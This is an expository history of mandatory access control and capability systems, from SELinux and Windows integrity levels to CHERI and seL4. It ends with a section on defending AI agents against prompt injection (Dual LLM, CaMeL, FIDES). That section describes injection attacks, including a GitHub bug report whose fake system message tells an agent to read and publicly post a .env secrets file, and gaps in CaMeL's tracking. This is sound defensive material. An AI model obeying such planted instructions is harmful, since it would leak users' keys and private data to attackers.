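Writing a policy for even nine daemons took a lot of work. Edge (2004), in *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*, looked up the rules for `ntpd`, a program that does little besides set the clock, and found the level of detail "rather eye opening". The policy defined types for the program's network port and for the file where it records clock drift. It also listed each kind of file and directory the program used, and allowed it to access a source of random numbers, open certain kinds of network connection and adjust its own priority.

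Edge also quotes Fedora's explanation that one strict policy could not suit its users' many environments, and that anyone with a non-default installation would have needed local expertise to manage it. The labelling work was therefore only part of the problem. The NSA and its contractors had already written tens of thousands of statements, but the policy failed because it described a standard machine and users changed theirs. The targeted policy left less room for such mismatches. Network daemons were a sensible place to start because strangers can send them data directly and they vary less in behaviour than a person at a desktop.

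The slowdown from SELinux is a less convincing explanation for why people turned it off. In early measurements, SELinux slowed seven broad performance tests by 2 to 16 percent.

### Asking users to write the rules

Fedora confined only the nine daemons, so a user who wanted to restrict a web browser or a downloaded game had to write a policy. *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested how well people could do this with SELinux and two alternatives.

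AppArmor, which the software company Novell was then promoting as easier to use, lists by name the files each program may open instead of labelling them. It can watch a program run and then ask the user to approve or refuse each action. FBAC-LSM, which Schreuders had created, starts from ready-made descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game". The user picks the descriptions that fit the program and fills in details such as where to save downloads.

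Of the 46 participants, 39 finished. Most were information technology students or members of Linux and security groups. Each participant used all three systems, in random order, to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game. The researchers had modified the game to behave like a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. They had also loosened some ordinary file permissions, so that in some cases only the new controls could stop the game.

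| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score out of 100 | 34.58 | 54.93 | 70.21 |
| Participants who put a policy for Opera into force | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Those policies under which Opera still ran | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Average time spent | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

Only 3 of 31 participants ended up with a working browser that SELinux confined. The 31 exclude seven people whose virtual machines froze at startup, apparently because of rules they had written. Some others left their policies in a mode that only recorded violations, probably without realising it.

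Participants spent less time with AppArmor, but some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, a habit that later studies of permission prompts for AI agents have also had to consider. Of those who enforced an AppArmor policy for the game, 74 percent let the game read the file of hashed passwords, which no game needs. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious. Learning rules from a program's behaviour works only if the program behaves well while the system is monitoring it, and Ross Anderson likewise warns that rules derived this way give little assurance that the policy is right.

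FBAC-LSM's win should be treated with some caution because one of the researchers had built it, although the participants were not told this. SELinux was also intended for experts rather than for the people in the study. The AppArmor policies that users put into force for Opera were slightly stricter on average than FBAC-LSM's, though they often stopped the browser from running. FBAC-LSM's "Web Browser" description allowed too much network access and, by mistake, access to another browser's settings.

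That mistake also shows the advantage of FBAC-LSM's approach, since an expert could correct the description once and improve every policy that used it. FBAC-LSM's users did better largely because someone else had already worked out what a browser needs.

### Linux defaults in 2026

Linux distributions came to rely on the same division of labour. When InternetNews' *AppArmor more user friendly than SELinux?* reported early results from the study, Red Hat used SELinux, while openSUSE and Ubuntu favoured AppArmor. Debian began enabling AppArmor by default in 2019. In 2025, openSUSE Tumbleweed switched its default for new installations from AppArmor to SELinux, and openSUSE Leap 16 and SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16 followed.

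As of 2026, new installations of Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and current SUSE systems enforce SELinux, and those of Ubuntu and Debian enforce AppArmor. The distributor supplies the rules. These policies cover many more services than Fedora's original nine, but most programs that a user starts after logging in still run with that user's full authority.

SELinux checks more kinds of operation than AppArmor. In its own comparison, the AppArmor project counts 217 points in the Linux kernel where SELinux can intervene, more than AppArmor has, but cautions against treating that number as a measure of security. The project argues that most users do not need SELinux's roles and sensitivity labels, and that AppArmor can cover a whole system if someone loads profiles for all its applications. Ordinary installations don't include a profile for every application, so AppArmor covers only part of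 the system by default.

### Biba's rules on FreeBSD

FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, has a module that implements Biba's strict integrity policy almost as he wrote it. The module appeared in FreeBSD 5.0 in 2003, with funding from the US Department of Defense. The *mac_biba* manual page in CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, describes labels with a grade from 0 to 65,535 and up to 256 compartments. If the labels of a program and an object cannot be compared, the module blocks all access between them.

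The module is off unless an administrator builds it into the kernel or loads it at boot. Everything then begins with a high label, and the administrator has to divide users into grades and compartments. FreeBSD's handbook suggests the module for a constrained web server, a test machine or a source code repository. It describes the module as less useful on personal workstations, routers and firewalls, which make up most of the computers people own.

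A companion module called LOMAC applies the low-water-mark policy. When a program's grade drops, it may already have a high-grade file mapped into its memory and could keep changing that file without asking the kernel to open it again. According to FreeBSD's *mac_lomac*, the module can therefore withdraw such access. Both modules also have a label, "equal", that exempts a program or object from the rules.

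FreeBSD shows that strict Biba can run on an ordinary operating system, at least if the administrator is willing to plan for it. But there is no reason to load the module before deciding what the labels should be, and FreeBSD leaves that decision to each site.

### Deriving labels from file permissions

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, tried to remove most of that work. Their Linux design, UMIP, has only two integrity levels for programs, high and low. A program starts at the level of the process that launched it and drops to low after it receives network traffic or reads a file that an attacker could have changed.

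UMIP takes its file labels from existing permissions. Linux distributors had long set permissions so that ordinary users could not change system files, and UMIP treats those restrictions as evidence that the files are important. A low-integrity program, even one running as root, may write to a system file only if everyone may write to it. A spare permission bit on each file records whether a low-integrity program has changed it. UMIP can therefore protect an important log file that contains untrusted data, a combination that a single Biba label cannot describe properly.

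A program's history matters because the same action can be routine or an attack. An administrator at the keyboard may need the command `insmod`, which loads new code into the kernel, but an attacker who breaks into a file-transfer service can start a command prompt and run it as the same user. Under UMIP, the attacker's copy inherits low integrity from the compromised service, so the kernel refuses to load the code.

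Without exceptions, these rules would have stopped remote administration, printing and email. Li and colleagues therefore let administrators name programs that could keep high integrity after receiving certain kinds of input, or access particular protected files while at low integrity. Their sample policy for a working server had entries for just 17 programs. The remote login service, for example, could receive network traffic without dropping to low integrity, so a flaw in that service could still give an attacker control of the whole machine.

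The researchers ran several common services for their group under UMIP for a few months. They also tested it against an attacker who had gained a root command prompt. UMIP blocked two well-known rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's control of a computer), theft of the password file and changes to a user's web pages. Most operations slowed by 5 percent or less, but basic reads and writes took 16 to 18 percent longer.

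The results suggest that a simple integrity model could have protected Linux servers without tens of thousands of rules. However, they come from one research group's own server, and UMIP assumed that its exceptional programs were trustworthy, whereas CW-Lite had asked developers to mark where programs filtered their input. Purdue University's *UMIP README* describes a module for Fedora Core 5 that needed no changes to applications, but UMIP never became part of standard Linux. Easy configuration was evidently not enough without a distributor to adopt and maintain the module.

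### Windows keeps half of Biba

Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007, gave every process an integrity level. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. Ordinary users' programs run at medium, programs with administrator rights at high and system services at system. Windows treats any object without a label as medium, so existing files and applications needed no labelling.

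By default, Windows enforces Biba's rule against writing up and drops his rule against reading down:

| Attempt | Biba's strict policy | Windows default |
|---|---|---|
| A low program changes a medium document | Blocked | Blocked |
| A medium program reads a low download | Blocked | Allowed |
| A low program reads a medium document | Allowed | Allowed |

Microsoft's *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista*, a 2006 post by Steve Riley, gives the example of an email attachment. Windows saves the attachment with a low label because it came from the internet. If the attachment is a harmful program and the user opens it, it runs at the low level and cannot change the user's documents. It can still read them, so, as Ross Anderson points out, malware at the low level can steal all of a user's data. An administrator can block lower-level programs from reading particular objects, but Windows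 does not do so by default.

Readers asked Riley why Microsoft had left out the rule against reading down. He first called it "more of a privacy control", which better describes the rule against reading up. He later explained, more convincingly, that Internet Explorer ran at low integrity, so the rule would have prevented a user working at medium integrity from reading anything the browser saved.

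Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* also explains why Windows does not lower a program's level after it reads untrusted data. The program may already have important files open. If Windows closed them, the program could fail, and if Windows left them open, other programs at the lower level could take control of it and use the files. Windows instead uses Biba's ring policy. Microsoft assumed that programs would check untrusted data or run at a low level when handling it, and conceded that Windows did not enforce this.

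Compatibility also shaped how Windows applied integrity levels. When Internet Explorer's restrictions might break an older application, Windows redirected the application's writes to a separate low-integrity folder. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, an administrator's personal settings stayed at medium integrity so that programs running with and without administrator rights could both change them. Low-integrity programs still could not change them, but the integrity levels did not protect them from ordinary medium-integrity programs.

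Accounts differ on how Windows used integrity levels for its own files. Ross Anderson writes that critical files are at the system level. Riley reported that Microsoft had left operating system files unlabeled, so Windows treated them as medium, and had protected them with access lists that let only the Windows installer change them. Riley worked at Microsoft and was describing the final design, so his account is probably more accurate for Vista. It also fits Anderson's statement that Microsoft did not end up using the model to protect the base system from its users, because that would have required even more confirmation prompts.

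One of Microsoft's design goals was that neither users nor administrators should have to configure anything. Vista had no graphical screen for managing the labels, and Riley said he knew of no compatibility problems they had caused. Unlike Fedora's strict policy, Windows integrity levels worked on customised machines, because they blocked so little of what existing programs did.

### Phones

Phone makers could enforce more, and Google did so in stages. It introduced SELinux in Android 4.3 in 2013 in permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them. Later that year, Android 4.4 began enforcing the rules for four critical system programs, including those that install and start apps. Android 5.0 extended enforcement to every domain in 2014. This gave Google time to find policy mistakes before they could stop phones from working.

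Google writes Android's main SELinux policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware. 8kSec's *Android SELinux Internals Part IV* shows how a phone stores the two parts separately. Some files translate older type names so that a new version of Android can work with a phone maker's older rules. Another file matches known denials to entries in a bug tracker, which suggests that the policy still needs regular maintenance. Google also lists permissions that no phone maker may grant, and its compatibility tests check that phones follow this list.

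App developers don't need to write SELinux policy for a new app, because Android puts the apps people install into a small number of shared domains. Android also gives each app its own Linux user identity, so ordinary file permissions keep one app out of another's private data. On a traditional Linux desktop, by contrast, all of a person's programs share one identity and are designed to open one another's files.

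Apple's iOS reaches a similar result without SELinux. Its sandbox gives each third-party app a private storage area and requires it to go through system services for anything outside, such as photos or contacts. Apple writes the sandbox rules, and an app can use certain protected features only if its signed code includes the matching permission, called an entitlement. The sandbox relies on the kernel framework that FreeBSD's developers built to support policies such as Biba's, but Apple supplied a different policy.

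Fedora's strict policy had failed because users changed their systems in unexpected ways. Phone owners can rarely make such changes, because the manufacturer controls the system software and most owners never gain root access. Android already had hundreds of thousands of apps when SELinux arrived, but those apps had always run in a sandbox that kept them out of each other's files. These conditions probably mattered more than any technical advantage of SELinux, because the same basic mechanism had been available on Linux desktops for a decade.

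### Is mandatory access control everywhere?

Ross Anderson's claim that all major operating systems now have mandatory access control holds up well for the first three degrees of adoption. Whether it holds for the fourth depends on the model.

| System | Available | On by default | Enforcing | Enforcing the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD's Biba module | Yes | No | Yes, once loaded | Yes, apart from objects labelled "equal" |
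| SELinux on Fedora and Red Hat | Yes | Yes | Yes, for confined programs | No, most users' programs are unconfined |
| AppArmor on Ubuntu and Debian | Yes | Yes | Yes, for programs with enforced profiles | No, many programs have no profile |
| Windows integrity levels | Yes | Yes | Yes, against writing up | No, programs may read down |
| SELinux on Android | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for type enforcement |
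| iOS sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all third-party apps | Not applicable, as it implements none of the formal models |

Android is the strongest case of full adoption in this history, but type enforcement is an easier model to satisfy than Biba's. It requires the system to check every access against a table but barely restricts the table's contents, so a badly written table that let low-integrity data reach critical programs would still satisfy the model. Biba's rules guarantee that such data cannot reach those programs, and none of these systems provides that guarantee on an ordinary installation.

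Anderson also writes that Windows "essentially uses the Biba model", while Microsoft says Vista did not try to implement any of the earlier models. Microsoft's description is more accurate, since Windows does not enforce Biba's rule against reading down.

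## 2004–2026: Capabilities in sandboxes, programming languages and processors

The capability computers of the 1970s, and later KeyKOS, EROS and E, mostly required people to abandon their existing software. From the mid-2000s, designers tried adding capabilities to what people already used, including Unix, Java, JavaScript and C. Some additions required very few changes to existing code, but developers often ignored them.

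### Capsicum's capability mode

When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a small number that it uses for later reads and writes. Miller and colleagues had pointed out that an open file is nearly a capability. But ordinary descriptors carry broad rights (even a read-only one lets a program change the file's permissions), and a program can always open more files by name. In 2010, *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, addressed both problems on FreeBSD. It attaches a list of permitted operations to a descriptor, chosen from about 60, and adds a capability mode in which global names stop working.

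One of the first programs they converted was tcpdump, which captures network traffic and prints it. It now runs in four steps:

1. It starts with its user's full authority and opens the network capture device.
2. It narrows the descriptors it holds. For example, it gives up the right to read from the keyboard but can still write to the screen.
3. It calls `cap_enter`. The kernel sets a flag that the program cannot clear and that any program it starts will inherit.
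4. It reads and prints packets. The kernel now refuses requests that use a global name, such as a file path, a process number or a network address.

In capability mode, a program can still receive descriptors from other programs and open files inside any directory for which it holds a descriptor. For example, a descriptor for `/lib` lets it open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. An attacker who takes over tcpdump with a malformed packet therefore gets little besides the capture device and the screen.

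Adding the call to `cap_enter` to tcpdump took two lines, and the whole change took about ten. tcpdump also looks up names for network addresses, and the system library read its settings file only at the first lookup, when the kernel no longer allowed it. Watson and colleagues therefore had to move the lookups to a separate background program.

The compression program gzip was harder, because it had to be split into one program that opens files and a confined one that processes their contents. The split added 409 lines, or 16 percent. An early version failed to pass the user's chosen compression level to the confined program. The compiler reported no error, and the researchers found the mistake only because gzip had become unexpectedly fast.

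They also compared six ways of confining the parts of Google's Chromium browser that process web pages:

| Mechanism | System | Lines of code or policy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Windows | 22,350 | Left network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
| seccomp, which limits a program's system calls | Linux | 11,301 | Let the sandbox read any file |
| chroot, which limits a program to one directory | Linux | 605 | Left network access unrestricted |
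| Seatbelt | Mac OS X | 560 | Granted broad rights, in a policy separate from the code |
| SELinux | Linux | 200 | Put all the sandboxes in one domain, where they could interfere with each other |
| Capsicum | FreeBSD | 100 | Left no separate policy for analysis tools to check |

The figure for Capsicum comes from its developers and covers a prototype. It was so low because Chromium's engineers had already divided the browser into processes that exchange messages. For most programs, that division takes the most work. Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest problem with their approach, because a programmer has to decide where to split a program and then debug the pieces as a distributed system.

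### Capsicum in use

FreeBSD has included Capsicum by default since 2014. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) searched the source code of 30,763 FreeBSD packages in 2023 and found that 43 used Capsicum. This count excludes FreeBSD's own base programs, such as tcpdump, so it measures adoption by outside developers. On a clean installation, 3 of the 47 processes running just after startup were using Capsicum.

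OpenBSD, a related system, offers a simpler control called pledge. A program declares which broad groups of operations it will need, and the kernel stops it if it tries anything else. On a new OpenBSD installation, 33 of 36 processes used pledge or unveil, a companion control for files.

The amount of code does not explain the difference. For gmid, a small server that runs on several systems, the Capsicum sandbox took 28 lines, pledge and unveil took 96, and seccomp took 549. But Capsicum's restrictions pass to every program that gmid starts, so gmid's developer first had to split the server in two. OpenBSD's developers had also put pledge into most of the background programs they ship. Among packages that other people wrote, OpenBSD's adoption rate was only 1.5 percent, ten times FreeBSD's.

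David Drysdale, a Google engineer, submitted a version of Capsicum for Linux in 2014, but the kernel's maintainers never merged it. In 2020, Linux added one piece of the idea, an option that keeps a file lookup inside a given directory.

### Safer subsets of Java and JavaScript

Java's object references are close to capabilities, but Java also lets any part of a program open files by name or share data through global variables. Joe-E, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop in the 2000s, was a subset of Java without those features. A checker rejected code that used them, and the code it accepted ran on standard Java. Programmers had to give up familiar library calls, and Joe-E found few users outside research.

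Google's Caja applied the same approach to web pages. A site that displayed a third-party widget had to run its JavaScript, which could normally read and change the whole page. Caja translated that code into a restricted form of JavaScript and gave it a stand-in for the page that covered only the widget's own area. Google used Caja in Google Sites and Apps Script, and Yahoo used it for third-party applications.

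In January 2021, Google archived the Caja project, explaining that it had not kept up with web security research and that people had reported several vulnerabilities in it. Apps Script had already moved to sandboxed frames, which browsers provide. A frame separates a widget less flexibly than Caja did, but nobody has to translate the widget's code, and browser makers fix any security flaws in frames.

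Hardened JavaScript, which grew out of work on Caja, is in use today. It does not need to translate code, because later versions of JavaScript removed many of the features that had made the language hard to confine. A program first freezes the built-in objects so one component cannot tamper with functions that the others rely on. It can then run each component in a compartment that contains only the objects its creator supplies.

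The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses Hardened JavaScript to restrict the many outside packages it includes, any of which might otherwise steal a user's keys. LavaMoat, a tool that examines the packages, drafts a list of what each one needs, which MetaMask's developers then review. Agoric, a company where Miller continued his work on capabilities, uses Hardened JavaScript to run contracts on a blockchain. MetaMask's and Agoric's software both handle money, so a single hostile package can cause large losses.

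### WebAssembly's system interface

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run in a sandbox, first in browsers and later on servers. A WebAssembly program can compute in its own memory, but for anything else it must call a function its host provides. Mozilla announced a standard set of such functions, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), in 2019. WASI's file handling is derived from Capsicum's through CloudABI, an experiment that kept Capsicum's rules and dropped the rest of Unix.

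Under WASI, a program can open only files inside directories that its host has given it. A user can give an image converter one folder of photographs, and the converter has no way to name a file anywhere else. Programmers often only need to recompile existing C code, which can still open files by path because the WASI version of the C library finds a suitable directory among those the host supplied.

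Fastly and Shopify accept programs compiled for WASI. Fastly runs customers' code on servers close to those customers' users, and Shopify runs small programs that merchants use to customise discounts and deliveries. Each company controls its whole platform, and most of the programs are short and written for that platform, so there is little old software to break.

### seL4 and Fuchsia

Two operating systems took the older, more demanding approach of building everything on capabilities. One of them, seL4, is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. Those programs can reach memory, devices and one another only through capabilities, which the kernel stores where no program can alter them.

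The distinctive feature of seL4 is proof. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, which tests the kernel as a way to confine AI agents, summarises what a computer has checked:

- The kernel's C code does what its abstract specification describes.
- A component can change only what its capabilities allow it to change.
- A component can learn only what its capabilities allow it to read.

These results hold for particular configurations and processors. They depend on the hardware working and the system starting up correctly, and they do not cover timing channels, in which one program signals another by how long an operation takes. They also do not establish that the capabilities were handed out sensibly. In Alhindi's example, an agent with the right to approve invoices can approve a false one.

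The first proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. That is about two lines per person per working day, or between three and four excluding work on reusable tools. Proof did not take much less work per line than in the Orange Book years, but it now covered the code as well as the design, and seL4 was much smaller than Digital's VAX security kernel.

Like Digital's kernel, seL4 can run an existing operating system in a virtual machine. Boeing used it on an unmanned helicopter in a US military research programme. Hired attackers controlled a Linux system on board but could not break out into the rest of the flight software. The Chinese carmaker NIO has built its SkyOS vehicle software on seL4. In both cases, one manufacturer selects all the software and a failure could kill someone.

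Google's Fuchsia is meant for consumers. Alhindi and Hallett (2025) write in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* that it represents all its resources as objects, which programs reach through unforgeable handles. In 2021, Google began replacing the software on its Nest Hub smart displays with Fuchsia, and owners noticed almost no difference.

Fuchsia did not replace Android on phones. Schoon (2026), in *Google rolling out minor Nest Hub update*, reported in October that Nest Hub displays were still getting small updates. This is weak evidence about Google's plans for the operating system.

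### CHERI's hardware-checked pointers

In C, a pointer is a memory address, and a program can turn almost any number into one. If a program asks for a 16-byte buffer and then reads the 17th byte, an ordinary processor returns whatever is stored next to the buffer, which might be a password. CHERI, a design that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010, turns each pointer into a capability that the processor checks.

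On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI pointer takes up 128 bits. Besides the address, it records where the buffer begins and ends and what the program may do with it. A hidden tag prevents programs from forging pointers, as on IBM's System/38. A program can narrow a pointer's range or rights but cannot widen them. If it tries to read the 17th byte of a 16-byte buffer, the processor raises an error.

These capabilities protect memory, not files or bank accounts. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, notes that they cannot prevent attacks that exploit faulty logic. By default, they also do not stop a program from using memory it has already freed, although CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices, does prevent this.

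### The share of code that changed

Most C programs don't depend on how pointers are represented, so developers can recompile them for CHERI with few changes. Capabilities Ltd (2021) adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in a three-month pilot. A presentation by Jenkinson (2024) covered web servers, kernels and language runtimes. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* and *Picking a CHERI Allocator* dealt with software that handles pointers more directly, namely the standard Ruby interpreter and the libraries that allocate memory for other programs.

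| Software | Share of lines changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop environment and applications | 0.026% | Capabilities Ltd |
| nginx web server | 0.08% (118 lines) | Jenkinson |
| Ruby interpreter | 0.077% (464 lines) | *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) |
| Operating system kernels and some language runtimes | 1–2% | Jenkinson |
| Memory allocators | 2.31% on average | *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) |

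The Ruby figure understates the work of porting, because the port left out the component that compiles Ruby code as it runs, and the interpreter still failed or skipped about 14 percent of the tests in its largest test suite. Even so, these fractions are far smaller than the one for Jif, where converting a poker game took more than twice as long as writing it.

Line counts can understate the work of porting, however. Faily analysed reports from teams that had up to a year to port defence software to Morello, an experimental CHERI computer from the chip designer Arm. One team changed only 39 lines of a 216,650-line library and added ten more to set up the build. But finding the affected lines sometimes took a long time. For example, a common build tool used pointer size to tell whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, which did not work with 128-bit pointers.

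The 15 teams also struggled with missing software packages, unstable drivers and debuggers that could not locate a crash. Almost every team complained about the documentation. One widely used networking framework at times carried 35 percent less traffic, though Faily could not tell whether CHERI or the experimental board was responsible. The teams also found that CHERI's tools caught memory errors that other tools missed.

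### What developers could not do

Alhindi and Hallett watched nine C programmers use CHERI for the first time. Each had read two introductory guides, 76 pages in all, and could explain what a CHERI capability is. The researchers excluded four other people who had not done the reading or could not answer basic questions about it. In a two-hour session, each participant ported an 89-line program and reviewed four proposed changes to other programs.

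The port required changing the types of five variables, and the compiler gave two warnings about them. All nine participants fixed the first, but eight needed more than one try. The second concerned a pointer stored as an ordinary integer, which loses the information that makes it a valid capability. Changing the type in one function silenced the warning, but the program still crashed because other functions handled the same value. Three participants never got the program to work.

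Seven of the nine programmers worked from the warnings without reading much of the code. Five were confident that the program would run despite the warnings, perhaps without CHERI's protection, when it would actually crash. Once stuck, many made changes almost at random. "I'm charging around just hoping to change things!" one said. Alhindi and Hallett call this floundering and distinguish it from confusion, because these programmers understood the theory but could not use it to fix the code.

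In the review task, participants should have accepted three of the four changes and rejected the other. They made the right decision 20 times out of 36, little better than chance. However, they could not see the complete programs, and the researchers cared more about their reasoning than their verdicts. The sample was also small, with nine beginners in a laboratory. Their explanations improved by the end of the session, so some of the difficulty should fade with practice. But Faily's teams also lacked examples and clear guidance, even though they had months and many had used Morello before.

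### CHERI chips in 2026

The first CHERI chips meant for sale are small ones for embedded devices. In April 2025, lowRISC (2025), a non-profit chip developer, announced that the British company SCI Semiconductor's ICENI range would be available that year. The first batch came back from the factory in early 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), a post by one of SCI's founders. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026) reported that by September, SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million. Another company, Codasip, licenses CHERI processor designs to firms that build them into their own chips.

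The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most activity was still evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The remaining barriers it listed included shortages of production chips and skills, gaps in certification and limited commercial demand. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, which makes its caution more credible.

### Why some uses spread

Small code changes made adoption easier but did not ensure it. Sandboxing gmid with Capsicum took fewer lines than any alternative, yet almost no other outside developers used Capsicum. Fuchsia replaced an entire operating system and still reached people's homes, because Google controlled all the software on the display and made the changes itself. OpenBSD's developers likewise changed their own background programs. A platform's owner can also stop doing this work, as Google did with Caja.

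Ordinary people who used capabilities did not have to manage them. The clearest example is the file dialog on a Mac. Since 2012, Apple has required new applications in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. When the user picks a file in the standard Open window, that choice gives the application permission to use the file. Watson and colleagues would call this window a powerbox. By contrast, the study participants who had to write SELinux rules for a web browser mostly failed.

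CHERI would be just as invisible to users, and most applications need few changes, but it lacks a large platform owner willing to put it into a product. The UK government, which funded much of the development, notes in its *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* that the chip supply chain is long, global and complex. Google was able to enforce SELinux on Android by changing its own software, but a phone maker adopting CHERI needs a new processor and an operating system that supports it. Apple, Google and Microsoft all contribute to CHERI, according to the CHERI Alliance, but in early 2026 even the organisations working on it mostly had development boards and prototypes.

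## 2023–2026: Integrity labels and data-flow tracking in AI agents

Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program that reads untrusted data can no longer change anything more trusted than that data. An AI agent needs a similar rule whenever it opens an email, because the model that reads the message also chooses which tools to call. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one model to read untrusted data and another to choose tools. Later systems added labels to this design, and their developers measured how many tasks the labels stopped agents from completing.

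### One model reads, another acts

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works as follows:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
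2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email may manipulate the quarantined model, but at worst that model will write a misleading summary. In Biba's terms, the privileged model follows the strict rule against reading down. As the one exception, Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model after checking that it is an item on a fixed list, such as a set of email categories.

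Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and one programming mistake that let outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use a manipulated summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

### CaMeL

Another weakness of the design is that it protects the choice of tools but not the data those tools receive. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this problem in 2025 when they introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to find them, so a hostile line in the notes can make it return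 the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool runs. In simplified form, the program for Bob's document might be:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
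title   = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and any value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. Here `address` comes from the notes, which an outsider might have edited, so it counts as untrusted. If the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops at the last line and can ask the user to approve the address.

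The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Dennis and Van Horn's unforgeable references, a tag does not give a program access to anything. The program can name any tool, and a separate policy checks the tags to determine whether the call is allowed. The tags are closer to the labels in Denning's lattice. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but that its security then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

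CaMeL needs its policies even though it fixes the program in advance. Garby and colleagues ran it with the policies switched off and gave it the task of reading a file and following the instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could call any tool.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, beyond the leak that Fenton had described in the 1970s. CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. When a program failed, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter started another attempt. Whether a policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues have a rival system to promote, but they found these gaps by studying the interpreter, and the gaps follow from how CaMeL works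 and do not depend on a benchmark.

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model must write its program without seeing any of the data. This works for sending Bob a document, but not for completing the tasks in a to-do list, where the choice of tools depends on the list's contents. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and updates the labels as it goes.

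Each tool result carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. The conversation has a context label, which covers everything the planning model has read so far. When the model reads a new result, FIDES applies the rule

new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the result.

As in the low-water-mark policy, one untrusted result makes the whole context untrusted. The new label also keeps only the readers that both parts allow. Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two rules:

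- **Trusted action:** a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the decision to make it and the arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data *d* to recipients *R* may go ahead only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

To keep the context trusted for longer, FIDES stores any result that would make the context label more restrictive in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it and accept the stricter label.

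Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES puts the emails in variables, and the quarantined model outputs yes or no. If the output is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The yes-or-no output comes from untrusted text and should strictly taint the context, but Costa and colleagues allow a policy to accept it because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker can still create a false meeting, but cannot make the agent send an email.

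FIDES does not track implicit flows, in which a program reveals a secret through the action it chooses. Costa and colleagues decided that tracking them would be too restrictive, because the agent could take almost no publicly visible action after reading confidential data.

### A hostile bug report

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates a version of FIDES from the company's Agent Framework, using an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker submits a plausible report about a failed build and ends it with a paragraph disguised as a system message. The paragraph tells the agent to read `.env`, a file of passwords and keys, and post its contents as a public reply.

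In this example, the planning model reads the report directly and falls for the trick.

| Call | Label on the result | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| `read_file(".env")` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| `post_comment` with the file's contents | None, as the call does not run | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because the context is private and the tool accepts only public data |
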